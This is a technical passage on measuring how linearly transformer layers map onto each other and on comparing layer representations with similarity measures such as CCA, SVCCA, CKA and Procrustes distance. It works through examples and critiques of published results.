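Yom Din and colleagues compared fitted matrices with copying the earlier layer's state unchanged, for every pair of layers in the 48-block GPT-2 and in a 24-block version of BERT, a model that fills in masked words. The fitted matrices had a higher held-out $R^2$ across both networks. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, so its blocks evidently change the states a great deal.

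They also mapped states to the final layer, applied the unembedding and compared the top token with the model's own predictions. In GPT-2's early layers, the top token matched the model's first choice 28 to 45% of the time and was among the model's ten most likely tokens 62 to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the fitted matrix matched the first choice more than 20 percentage points more often than copying did. In BERT's first ten layers, copying almost never produced a top token that the full model ranked highly.

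Some next words are easy to guess from the current word alone. A matrix fitted to final states can learn such associations from its training data, even if the early layers don't compute them, so not all of these matches show that the model has settled on its answer early.

The matrices transferred fairly well between Wikipedia and news sentences. Using a matrix fitted to the other source lowered the rate of first-choice matches by 5.5 to 8% in relative terms for a 24-block GPT-2, and changed it by about 1% or less for BERT.

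### Why neighbouring layers score 0.99

A much higher figure comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They studied language models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others, and defined a linearity score,

$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ contain the states at two layers after subtracting the means and scaling each matrix to norm 1. This equals the pooled $R^2$ on the data used for the fit. For neighbouring layers it was about 0.99.

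When Razzhigaev and colleagues predicted only the block update, the difference between the two layers' states, the score dropped considerably. They attribute the high score for predicting the full later state partly to the small size of the updates.

A small update is enough to produce such a score, as in the earlier example with variances of 99 and 1. If a block adds an uncorrelated update with 1% of the stream's variance, copying the old stream gives an $R^2$ of $1/1.01 \approx 0.990$, even if the update is pure noise.

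The two scores are linked exactly. Adding the identity matrix to the best map for the update gives the best map for the new stream, and both maps make the same errors. If $q$ is the update's variance as a share of the new stream's variance, then

$$R^2_{\text{update}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{stream}}}{q}.$$

A stream score means little unless the size of the update, $q$, is also known. With a stream score of 0.99, the update's own $R^2$ is 0 if $q$ is 1%, 0.5 if $q$ is 2%, and 0.9 if $q$ is 10%.

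The score should also fall with the distance between layers, even if every block is linear. If each of 32 blocks adds an uncorrelated update with 1% of the current variance, the $R^2$ for predicting the last state from the first is $1.01^{-32} \approx 0.73$.

Update size also varies with depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the length of each update relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The ratio dropped sharply near the middle layers and rose again only in the last few. Neighbouring layers in the second half will therefore tend to have higher linearity scores, regardless of what those blocks compute.

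Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the stream's linearity decreased on average during pretraining. Fine-tuning on specific tasks made the updates more linear in every case they tried, by 0.004 to 0.38. They also trained small models with a penalty that pulled neighbouring layers' states towards the same direction. The blocks' updates became less linear even though neighbouring states became more similar. The average score of a 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

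### Feed-forward parts on their own

Whipp avoids the problem of the residual stream by predicting a feed-forward block's output from its input. This also makes the unexplained remainder easier to interpret. The block doesn't use information from other positions, so apart from estimation error, the remainder must come from the block's nonlinearity.

The three models have 12 blocks and 768 units per layer. The table gives held-out $R^2$ for each block.

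| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The linearity of GPT-2's feed-forward parts ranges from 0.22 to 0.996, so a single number can't summarize it. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function but very different linearity profiles. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and doesn't follow from the architecture.

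However, the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of learning. As Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass*, Pythia models run attention and the feed-forward part in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part receives a stream that already includes the same block's attention output. This design difference could contribute to the difference in profiles.

The profiles hardly changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, and their correlations with the original profiles were between 0.95 and 0.99. Individual values are less certain. For GPT-2's eleventh block, Whipp reports 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens, and an average of 0.43 when each fifth of the data served in turn as the test set.

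Whipp also tested whether the curvature consists of simple products, as in the example $y = x_1x_2$. Adding 16 terms to the linear map, each a product of weighted sums of the inputs, raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in the median block and by 0.13 at most. The computation that the linear map misses must therefore be more complicated than a few products.

All three models are very small by current standards. In two blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, $R^2$ was only 0.04 to 0.07. Two blocks can't establish a trend, but these low values are a reason not to assume that the higher values hold in larger models.

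### Rotation and shear

A fitted matrix can rotate the states, stretch them or do both, so it helps to separate the two effects. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin fitted one rotation to about 250,000 token states and applied it to a separate set of directions representing concepts.

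The rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Leaving them unchanged gave 0.76. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer, and a pure turn of that size would give copying an $R^2$ of

$$2\cos 29^\circ - 1 \approx 0.75,$$

so the figures fit together well. Because Oskin did not fit the rotation to the concept directions, its success is good evidence that successive layers express much the same content in gradually turning coordinates.

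A rotation does much worse for token states over longer spans, capturing only 0.33 of the change across layers 1 to 6 and 0.38 across layers 8 to 11. As a check, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it with a score of 1.00. The states also grew in length by a factor of 1.59 over the first span and 1.74 over the second, and a rotation can't change length. Oskin concludes that the network produces its answer by adding new content to the stream rather than by turning existing content towards the output.

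Oskin also used these models to test whether least-squares maps match averaged Jacobians. For a layer's update, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real states, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. Under Stein's lemma, the two should match for Gaussian states, so they seem to differ on real states mainly because those states are not Gaussian.

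In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin asks how much of each layer's update a fixed map can account for. Oskin fitted a full linear map and a rotation from each layer to the next, then scored both on token positions not used for fitting. The difference between the two scores measures the shear, the part of the map that reshapes the residual stream instead of rotating it. Oskin tested two models, one with the usual GELU activation and one with a sigmoid.

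| Model | Full map | Rotation | Median shear | Shear in the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 74% | 63% | 11 points | 35 points |
| Sigmoid | 79% | 66% | 11 points | 50 points |

Most of the explained part is rotation, and the first layer reshapes the stream far more than later ones do.

The percentages are not values of $R^2$, though. For an actual update $\Delta$ and a predicted update $\hat\Delta$, Oskin's measure is

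$$s = \left(\frac{\sum \langle \Delta,\ \hat\Delta/\|\hat\Delta\| \rangle^2}{\sum \|\Delta\|^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The square root makes the share look larger. 74% of the length is $0.74^2 \approx 55\%$ of the squared length. The score also doesn't depend on the prediction's length or on whether it points forwards or backwards. If the true update is $(3,4)$, predictions of $(1,0)$, $(10,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ all score 60%, although the last two are worse than predicting no update.

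Oskin claims that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of its input. This is too strong, because the map accounts for at most about 55% of the squared length of the updates. The maps still have some predictive value, since Oskin reports a positive held-out $R^2$ at every depth.

### Replacing layers with linear maps

$R^2$ gives the most weight to directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that affect later layers most. A more direct test is to put the linear map into the network and measure the effect on its predictions. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

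Whipp replaced one feed-forward part at a time:

| Model and block | $R^2$ | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 2 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 4 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 11 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Before any block was replaced, perplexity was about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that replacing a block with a linear map will do little damage. In llama-160m, replacing the first block with a map that explained 96% of the variance did far more damage than replacing the eleventh with a map that explained 56%.

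*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that eight of 768 directions in GPT-2 held 95% of the variance. Keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441, so the low-variance directions must carry information that the model needs.

The same paper fitted linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B. $R^2$ rose from 0.168 for the first block to 0.930 for the last. Replacing the last block alone cut its parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million and increased perplexity by only 1.71. But replacing five blocks in sequence increased perplexity by 151, while $R^2$ fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement's errors stay in the residual stream and change the states that later blocks receive. A block that is nearly linear on ordinary states may be much less linear on these altered ones.

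Oskin also found that replacing many layers changed predictions more than replacing one. When a linear map replaced one layer's output at the predicting position, the GELU model kept its top token in a median of 92% of cases. When maps replaced all the layers at that position, it kept the token in only about a quarter of cases. Oskin tested only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, and less confident predictions would probably change more easily.

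A replacement should also beat removing the layer. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) replaced the feed-forward networks in a 12-layer BERT with linear maps, working backwards from the last layer so that the remaining original layers kept their usual inputs. They then fine-tuned the model to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and it did about as well as one with the same networks removed. The linear maps apparently added nothing that fine-tuning couldn't supply. However, they were trained by gradient descent for only three passes through the data, so the exact least-squares maps might have done better.

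Razzhigaev and colleagues found that replacing a model's most linear layers with linear maps increased perplexity less than removing those layers did. They had trained the maps further to imitate the original layers.

Further training makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Whipp replaced GPT-2's second feed-forward part with a linear map and fine-tuned the map on Wikipedia text, which brought perplexity to 6.9 below the original model's. Fine-tuning the original part the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7. The improvement came from adapting to Wikipedia, which the linear map was less able to do.

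Linear maps can still save computation when a model is allowed to stop early. Yom Din and colleagues let 24-block models stop once a middle layer's prediction was confident enough. At 95% agreement with the full model, fitted maps saved about 3.3 layers in GPT-2, compared with 1.4 for copying the middle layer's representation unchanged. In BERT, they saved 4.8 layers, compared with 3.5.

Yom Din and colleagues also used linear maps to replace only one type of component at a time, in every block from a chosen layer to the end. Replacing attention did less harm than replacing the feed-forward parts or the normalisation, even though a linear map of one token's state can't bring in information from other tokens. They suggest that attention often finishes gathering context in the early layers.

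### Maps from a shallow model to a deep one

Csordás and colleagues used linear maps to study whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more layers. They trained a map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, a deeper model with the same tokenizer. For each pair of layers, they measured the length of the prediction error relative to the length of the true state.

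Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer about halfway through the large one. Csordás and colleagues argue that if the large model used its extra depth for new computations, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. They conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one.

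The pattern supports a common order of processing, but the conclusion goes further than that. The pattern shows which layers match best, but even the best match leaves an unexplained remainder, which could come from new computations. Both models must start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next, which alone would tend to align their early and late layers. The error measure also divides by the full length of the state rather than its distance from the mean, so predicting only the mean can give a small error if the mean is large.

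Other experiments in the same paper give the conclusion some independent support. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, although the second-half layers still mattered for the current prediction. The model also did not rely more on its later layers for harder maths problems or questions with more reasoning steps.

### Ill-conditioned data, outlier units and small samples

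Ill-conditioned data slowed the training of Whipp's map for GPT-2 so much that it stopped at an $R^2$ of 0.25 instead of 0.95. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Training is stable only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. If the largest variance is 30 million times the smallest, halving the error in the weakest direction takes about 10 million steps. Whipp's map needed only about 50,000 because the weakest directions contribute little to the prediction.

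The exact formula has no such delay, but it requires inverting the covariance matrix. A ratio of 30 million can wipe out all of the roughly seven digits of precision in 32-bit numbers, so 64-bit numbers are safer. Another common remedy is a ridge penalty, which Oskin uses in *Through the Looking Glass*. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which keeps the weights on weak directions from becoming very large but makes the fit to the training data slightly worse.

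The pooled $R^2$ weights units by their variance, so one outlier unit can make a fit look better than it is. In GPT-2's third feed-forward part, Whipp found a pooled $R^2$ of 0.996 but a median unit $R^2$ of 0.16, and a rank-1 map achieved at least 90% of the full map's score. In Pythia's first feed-forward part, the pooled $R^2$ was 0.92 and the median was 0.89, and a map needed rank 376 to reach the same 90%. Of the two, only Pythia's part is linear across most of its units. In TinyLlama, the median unit's $R^2$ was negative, so the low pooled scores there came from a few high-variance units.

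Scores based on cosine similarity have a related problem. If all the states at a layer point in similar directions, almost any prediction will have a high cosine similarity to the truth. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by calculating

$$\frac{\gamma - c}{1 - c},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average similarity between the predicted and true outputs and $c$ is the average similarity between random pairs of true outputs. A similarity of 0.9 is worth only 0.5 if random pairs already have a similarity of 0.8.

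Fitting a map on too few examples raises its scores on the fitting data and lowers its scores on held-out data. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ input units, the states are Gaussian, and the errors are unrelated to them. The fitted map then leaves about $1 - p/n$ times as much variance unexplained as the best possible linear map on the fitting data, and about $1 + p/(n-p-1)$ times as much on new data. Yom Din and colleagues fitted 1,600 units with 9,000 examples. If the best possible map left 20% of the variance unexplained, their fitted map would leave about 16% on the fitting data and 24% on new data. Their held-out scores are therefore probably somewhat lower than the best linear map would get.

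A linear map's score on the data used to fit it is meaningless when there are more units than examples. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applies the linearity score of Razzhigaev and colleagues to two models that process both text and images, and reports that text tokens behave almost perfectly linearly from layer to layer. But it uses only 1,563 text tokens, with 4,096 units each, and fits and scores the map on the same tokens. Unless some of the states coincide, a linear map from 4,096 units can fit 1,563 examples exactly, even if the later states are random. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, though random targets would still score about 0.19.

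Their score for block updates is also inflated. They subtract one normalised layer from the next without rescaling the difference, so the quantity to predict is tiny. If the two normalised layers have an overall cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference has a squared norm of $2 - 2 \cdot 0.99 = 0.02$. Predicting zero for every update would then score 0.98.

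## How do similarity measures score two layers, and what do they ignore?

A language model with 32 blocks has 33 layers of states, counting the embeddings, so there are 528 pairs to compare. Similarity measures reduce each pair to one number. Each measure ignores certain changes to a layer, such as a rotation, and measures that ignore different changes can give very different scores to the same pair.

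Suppose layers $X$ and $Y$ each have two uncorrelated features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. The layers share one feature, and the other two are unrelated to each other. If the shared feature is the one with variance 100, the layers have 99% of their variance in common, compared with 1% if it is the other one. In both cases, they share half of their features.

In the formulas, $X$ and $Y$ are matrices with one row for each of $n$ examples and with each column's mean subtracted. Subtracting the means makes all the measures ignore a constant vector added to a layer. $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the layers' covariance matrices, and $\Sigma_{XY} = X^\top Y/n$ contains the covariances between units in one layer and units in the other.

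### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s units and the weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. To compute all the pairs at once, one rescales each layer so that its covariance matrix becomes the identity, which is called whitening, and takes a singular value decomposition:

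$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2} = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p)\,V^\top.$$

Here $p$ is the width of the narrower layer and the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. Klabunde and colleagues list two common scores, the mean of the $\rho_i$ and the mean of their squares. In the two-feature example, the shared feature has a correlation of 1 and the other pair has 0, so the mean squared correlation is 0.5 whichever feature the layers share.

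Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the CCA score, because the same weighted sums can still be formed from the layer's neurons. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) argues that this invariance suits neural networks, since a representation typically passes through an affine map before the network uses it.

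CCA also ignores any extra information in the wider layer. If a 200-unit layer contains everything in a 50-unit layer plus 150 unrelated directions, all 50 canonical correlations are 1, and so is their mean. A perfect score shows that the narrower layer can be computed linearly from the wider one, but not that the two hold the same information.

### Why the number of examples matters

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove a limit on measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. If two layers each have at least as many units as there are examples, and the examples' representations in each layer are linearly independent, such a measure gives both layers the same score when comparing them with any third layer.

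The proof constructs a map from one layer to the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ have $n$ linearly independent rows and $p \ge n$ columns. Appending $p - n$ suitable rows to each gives two invertible square matrices, $X'$ and $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $X'A = Y'$, so the first $n$ rows give $XA = Y$. A measure that ignores invertible maps must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score.

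For example, take two inputs and two units. Let $X$ contain the rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $Y$ contain $(5,5)$ and $(5,6)$. The two inputs are at right angles in $X$ and point in nearly the same direction in $Y$. The matrix $A = Y$ is invertible and turns $X$ into $Y$, so the measure cannot register the difference. (Subtracting the means removes one dimension, so with centred data the problem starts at $n - 1$ units.)

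Scores are too high well before this limit. The mean squared canonical correlation equals the $R^2$ from predicting the whitened $X$ from $Y$ on the fitting data, so it is about $p/n$ for two unrelated layers of pure noise with $p$ units each. With 4,096 units, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 tokens would give a score of about 0.41 and 100,000 tokens about 0.04. Image networks can be much wider. A layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 98,304 units if every location counts separately, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small images.

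Kornblith and colleagues also object that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns first along high-variance directions, so a linear map that rescales a layer changes how the network trains. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar high-variance directions.

*Variance Is Not Importance* showed in GPT-2 that high-variance directions aren't necessarily important. A measure that weights directions by variance may miss some that the network depends on, but weighting them all equally may give too much weight to noise.

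### SVCCA and projection weighting

Two variants of CCA try to reduce the influence of noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first keeps only the highest-variance directions of each layer, enough to explain 99% of its variance. It then applies CCA to them and averages the correlations. To justify dropping the rest, the paper shows that a CIFAR-10 classifier was nearly as accurate with only the first 25 directions that SVCCA found in a 512-unit layer as with the whole layer.

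SVCCA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, but it ignores other invertible maps only if its variance cutoff keeps the same directions. The cutoff can change the score drastically. In the two-feature example, the large feature alone explains $100/101 = 99.01\%$ of the variance, so SVCCA drops the small one from both layers. The score is then 1 if the layers share the large feature and 0 if they share only the small one.

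That result depends on applying the threshold to variance, as Raghu and colleagues describe it. The formula in their appendix instead sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. With that formula, the large feature accounts for only $10/11 = 91\%$ of the total, so both features stay and the score is 0.5 in either case.

Morcos and colleagues keep all the directions but weight them. If $h_i$ is the weighted sum of $X$'s units in the $i$th canonical pair, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$th column of $X$, the score of projection-weighted CCA is

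$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

Directions that account for more of $X$'s activations therefore get more weight. In the example, the weights are in a 10 to 1 ratio, so the score is 0.91 if the layers share only the large feature and 0.09 if they share only the small one.

Morcos and colleagues chose this weighting after comparing layers during training with their final versions. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had stabilised. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the least stable ones kept varying, and the researchers interpret these varying directions as noise. They also tested the measures on artificial data, mixing shared signals with weaker, unrelated noise in 200 units. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean of the correlations fell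 sharply, the weighted mean barely changed, and SVCCA was in between.

The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the layers can change the score. Rotating $X$ can also change it, because each weight sums absolute values over the individual units of $X$. If $X$ has the units $h_1 + 0.71h_2$ and $0.71h_2$, and $Y$ contains $h_1$ and an unrelated unit, the score is 0.41. Rotating $X$ by 45 degrees can turn its units into $0.71h_1 + h_2$ and $0.71h_1$, which raises the score to 0.59 even though the geometry of the layer is the same.

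### Regression R² as a similarity score

The $R^2$ of a least-squares map can also serve as a similarity score. For predicting $X$ from $Y$, it is

$$R^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

where the columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the columns of $Y$. Any invertible linear map of the predictor $Y$ leaves this score unchanged, since the fit can undo it. For the target $X$, the score ignores only rotations and uniform scaling.

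Kornblith and colleagues show that $R^2$ is closely related to projection-weighted CCA. Squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights turns its weighted mean into exactly $R^2$. The squares also make $R^2$ independent of rotations, so in the last example it is 0.5 before and after the rotation.

In the two-feature example, $R^2$ is 0.99 or 0.01. It is the same in both directions because the layers have the same variances, but $R^2$ isn't symmetric in general.

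### Linear CKA

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between examples. For each layer, it takes the dot product of every pair of examples' representations. With $n$ examples, this gives an $n \times n$ matrix, $XX^\top$ for one layer and $YY^\top$ for the other. CKA then treats each matrix as one long vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The score is high if examples that are similar at one layer tend to be similar at the other. As *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains, the normalisation keeps the score between 0 and 1.

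An equivalent formula uses the units instead of the examples:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_X\|_F\,\|\Sigma_Y\|_F}.$$

The two agree because $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$. One can therefore work with whichever matrices are smaller.

In the two-feature example, both covariance matrices have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their norms are both $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{10001}$, so the denominator is 10,001. If the layers share the large feature, the only nonzero entry of $\Sigma_{XY}$ is 100 and

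$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{10001} \approx 0.9999.$$

If they share the small one, the only nonzero entry is 1 and CKA is $1/10001 \approx 0.0001$. CCA gives 0.5 both times.

CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling, but not stretching by different amounts in different directions. It can therefore be close to 0 even when a linear map predicts one layer perfectly from the other. For the earlier pair of layers $(10a,\ 0.1b)$ and $(0.1a,\ 10b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, regression and CCA both score 1, while CKA is 0.0002.

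A high score requires the layers to vary together across the same inputs. Two layers with identical covariance matrices can have a CKA of 0 if their features are unrelated. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) distinguishes the alignment of covariances within each layer from the alignment of covariances across layers, which CKA measures.

CKA can still distinguish between layers that have more units than examples, but it is subject to sampling error. If both layers are independent noise with equal variance in all $p$ units, CKA computed on $n$ examples is about $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many units as examples.

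### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart matching examples remain after the best rotation or reflection of one layer. Averaging over examples, it is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \tfrac1n\|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_X + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_Y - 2\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. In the two-feature example, $d$ is $\sqrt{202 - 200} \approx 1.4$ if the layers share the large feature and $\sqrt{202-2} \approx 14.1$ if they share the small one. The distance ignores rotations but not scale, so doubling one layer changes it.

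To remove overall scale as well, one can use the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_X\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_Y}}.$$

The cosine is $100/101$ in the first case and $1/101$ in the second, which gives angles of 8 and 89 degrees.

In *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) show that these closed formulas also work for layers of different widths. The formulas give the same result as adding units that are always zero to the narrower layer and then finding the best rotation. They also prove that one can compute both quantities from the matrices of dot products between examples, without fitting a rotation. A Procrustes distance of 0 means that the distance between any two examples is the same in both layers. Harvey, Larsen and Williams found only a loose relationship between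 the cosine of $\theta$ and CKA, so the two aren't interchangeable.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, put Procrustes distance and CCA into one family. Before the rotation, they partly whiten each layer:

$$X_\alpha = X\left(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\right), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the layer is unchanged, and the angle is the $\theta$ above. At $\alpha = 0$ the layer is fully whitened, and the cosine of the angle is the mean canonical correlation. Values in between reduce differences in variance without removing them. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the standard deviations of 10 and 1 become 5.5 and 1. The cosine is then 0.97 if the layers share the large feature and 0.03 if they share the small one.

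Williams and colleagues also adapt these metrics to convolutional layers, whose units form a grid. If one flattens the grid into a long vector, a measure that ignores rotations also ignores any fixed shuffling of the locations. They therefore propose a metric that ignores shifts of the whole grid but not arbitrary rearrangements.

### Symmetry and true distances

The table compares the measures on the two-feature example.

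| Measure | Changes it ignores | Symmetric? | Large feature shared | Small feature shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | Any invertible linear map | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Any invertible map of $Y$; uniform scaling of $X$ | No | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Regression $R^2$, $X$ from $Y$ | Any invertible map of $Y$; rotation and uniform scaling of $X$ | No | 0.990 | 0.010 |
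| Cosine of the Procrustes angle | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Except for SVCCA's, the scores differ because some measures weight variance more strongly than others. The large feature counts as much as the small one in CCA, 10 times as much in projection-weighted CCA, 100 times as much in regression and the Procrustes angle, and 10,000 times as much in CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised version of CCA can move continuously between CCA, regression and CKA. No setting is neutral, so a score should be reported with the name of the measure and, ideally, a second score from a measure that weights variance differently.

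A distance must be symmetric and must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from $A$ to $C$ directly can't be longer than going through $B$. Williams and colleagues point out that CCA and CKA scores break this rule. For example, three one-unit layers can have a correlation of 0.87 between $A$ and $B$, 0.87 between $B$ and $C$, and 0.5 between $A$ and $C$. If the distance were one minus the canonical correlation, going through $B$ would add up to 0.27, but going directly would be 0.5. If it were one minus CKA, going through $B$ would add up to 0.5 (0.25 for each part), but going directly would be 0.75.

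Converting the correlations to angles with the arccosine fixes this. The angles here are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which satisfy the rule exactly. The arccosine of the mean canonical correlation is a true distance, and so are the Procrustes distance and its angular version. The arccosine of CKA is also a true distance, because CKA is the cosine of an angle. A true distance in this sense can be 0 between two different layers if they differ only by a change the measure ignores.

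To prove that their metrics are distances, Williams and colleagues require each allowed map to preserve lengths and to have an inverse that is also allowed. General linear maps don't preserve lengths, so the method whitens the layers first and then only rotates them.

The triangle inequality matters for methods such as clustering, which assume that two layers close to a third are also close to each other. It also makes adding up the distances between layers meaningful. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses shape metrics this way, treating a network's successive layers as points on a path. A true distance offers little advantage for ranking which layers are most alike, because taking the arccosine of a score never changes the ranking.

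### How to read a layer heatmap

Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with the layers in order along the rows and columns and each cell coloured by the score of that pair. In a heatmap of one network, the diagonal compares each layer with itself and has the highest possible score. If the measure is symmetric, this heatmap is symmetric about the diagonal. When the rows and columns come from different networks, high scores along the diagonal mean that layers at the same depth resemble each other.

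A bright band that fades away from the diagonal suggests gradual change. A bright square means that the measure scores a run of consecutive layers as nearly the same, and a sharp edge between two squares marks a large change at one layer. But under CKA, a single direction can cause such an edge. If a layer keeps all 100 of the previous layer's features, each with variance 1, and adds one unrelated feature with variance 100, the CKA between the two layers is only 0.10.

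In a transformer, the residual stream alone produces a fading band. If the 32 uncorrelated 1% updates from the earlier example are spread over directions in the same proportions as the stream, CKA falls from 0.99 between neighbouring layers to 0.73 between the first and last states, just as $R^2$ did. Squares, stripes and sharp edges are therefore more informative than a smooth band, but they can also reflect the architecture.

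Kornblith and colleagues' heatmap of a 62-layer residual network showed a grid, because states after a residual connection resembled one another but not the activations inside the blocks. Raghu and colleagues saw stripes in heatmaps of residual networks for a similar reason. In their ordinary convolutional network, a normalisation layer that rescales each unit separately had a similarity score of almost 1 with the layer before it, because CCA ignores rescaling. The score was slightly below 1 only because rescaling changed which directions passed the 99% cut.

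Kornblith and colleagues also used heatmaps to find layers that a network may not need. They repeated the layers of a plain convolutional network two, four and eight times and trained each version on CIFAR-10. Doubling the depth to 18 layers raised average accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the 66-layer version reached only 91.3%. In its heatmap, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer also stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so in this case a different method confirmed the interpretation of the heatmap.

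They also compared networks of different depths. The deeper network's extra layers matched positions between the layers of the shallower one. Csordás and colleagues later found a similar stretched pattern when they fitted linear maps between two Qwen language models.

### Lower layers settle first

Heatmaps can also compare a network with itself at different stages of training. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. At several points in training, they used SVCCA to compare every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input generally reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top layers.

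This suggested a way to save computation, called freeze training. Each layer stops being updated after a share of the training time equal to its relative depth, so a layer halfway up the network stops changing halfway through training. Averaged over ten runs, this reduced the computation needed for training and slightly improved accuracy on new images. If the lower layers had still needed important changes, freezing them should have lowered accuracy, so the experiment supports the conclusion independently of SVCCA.

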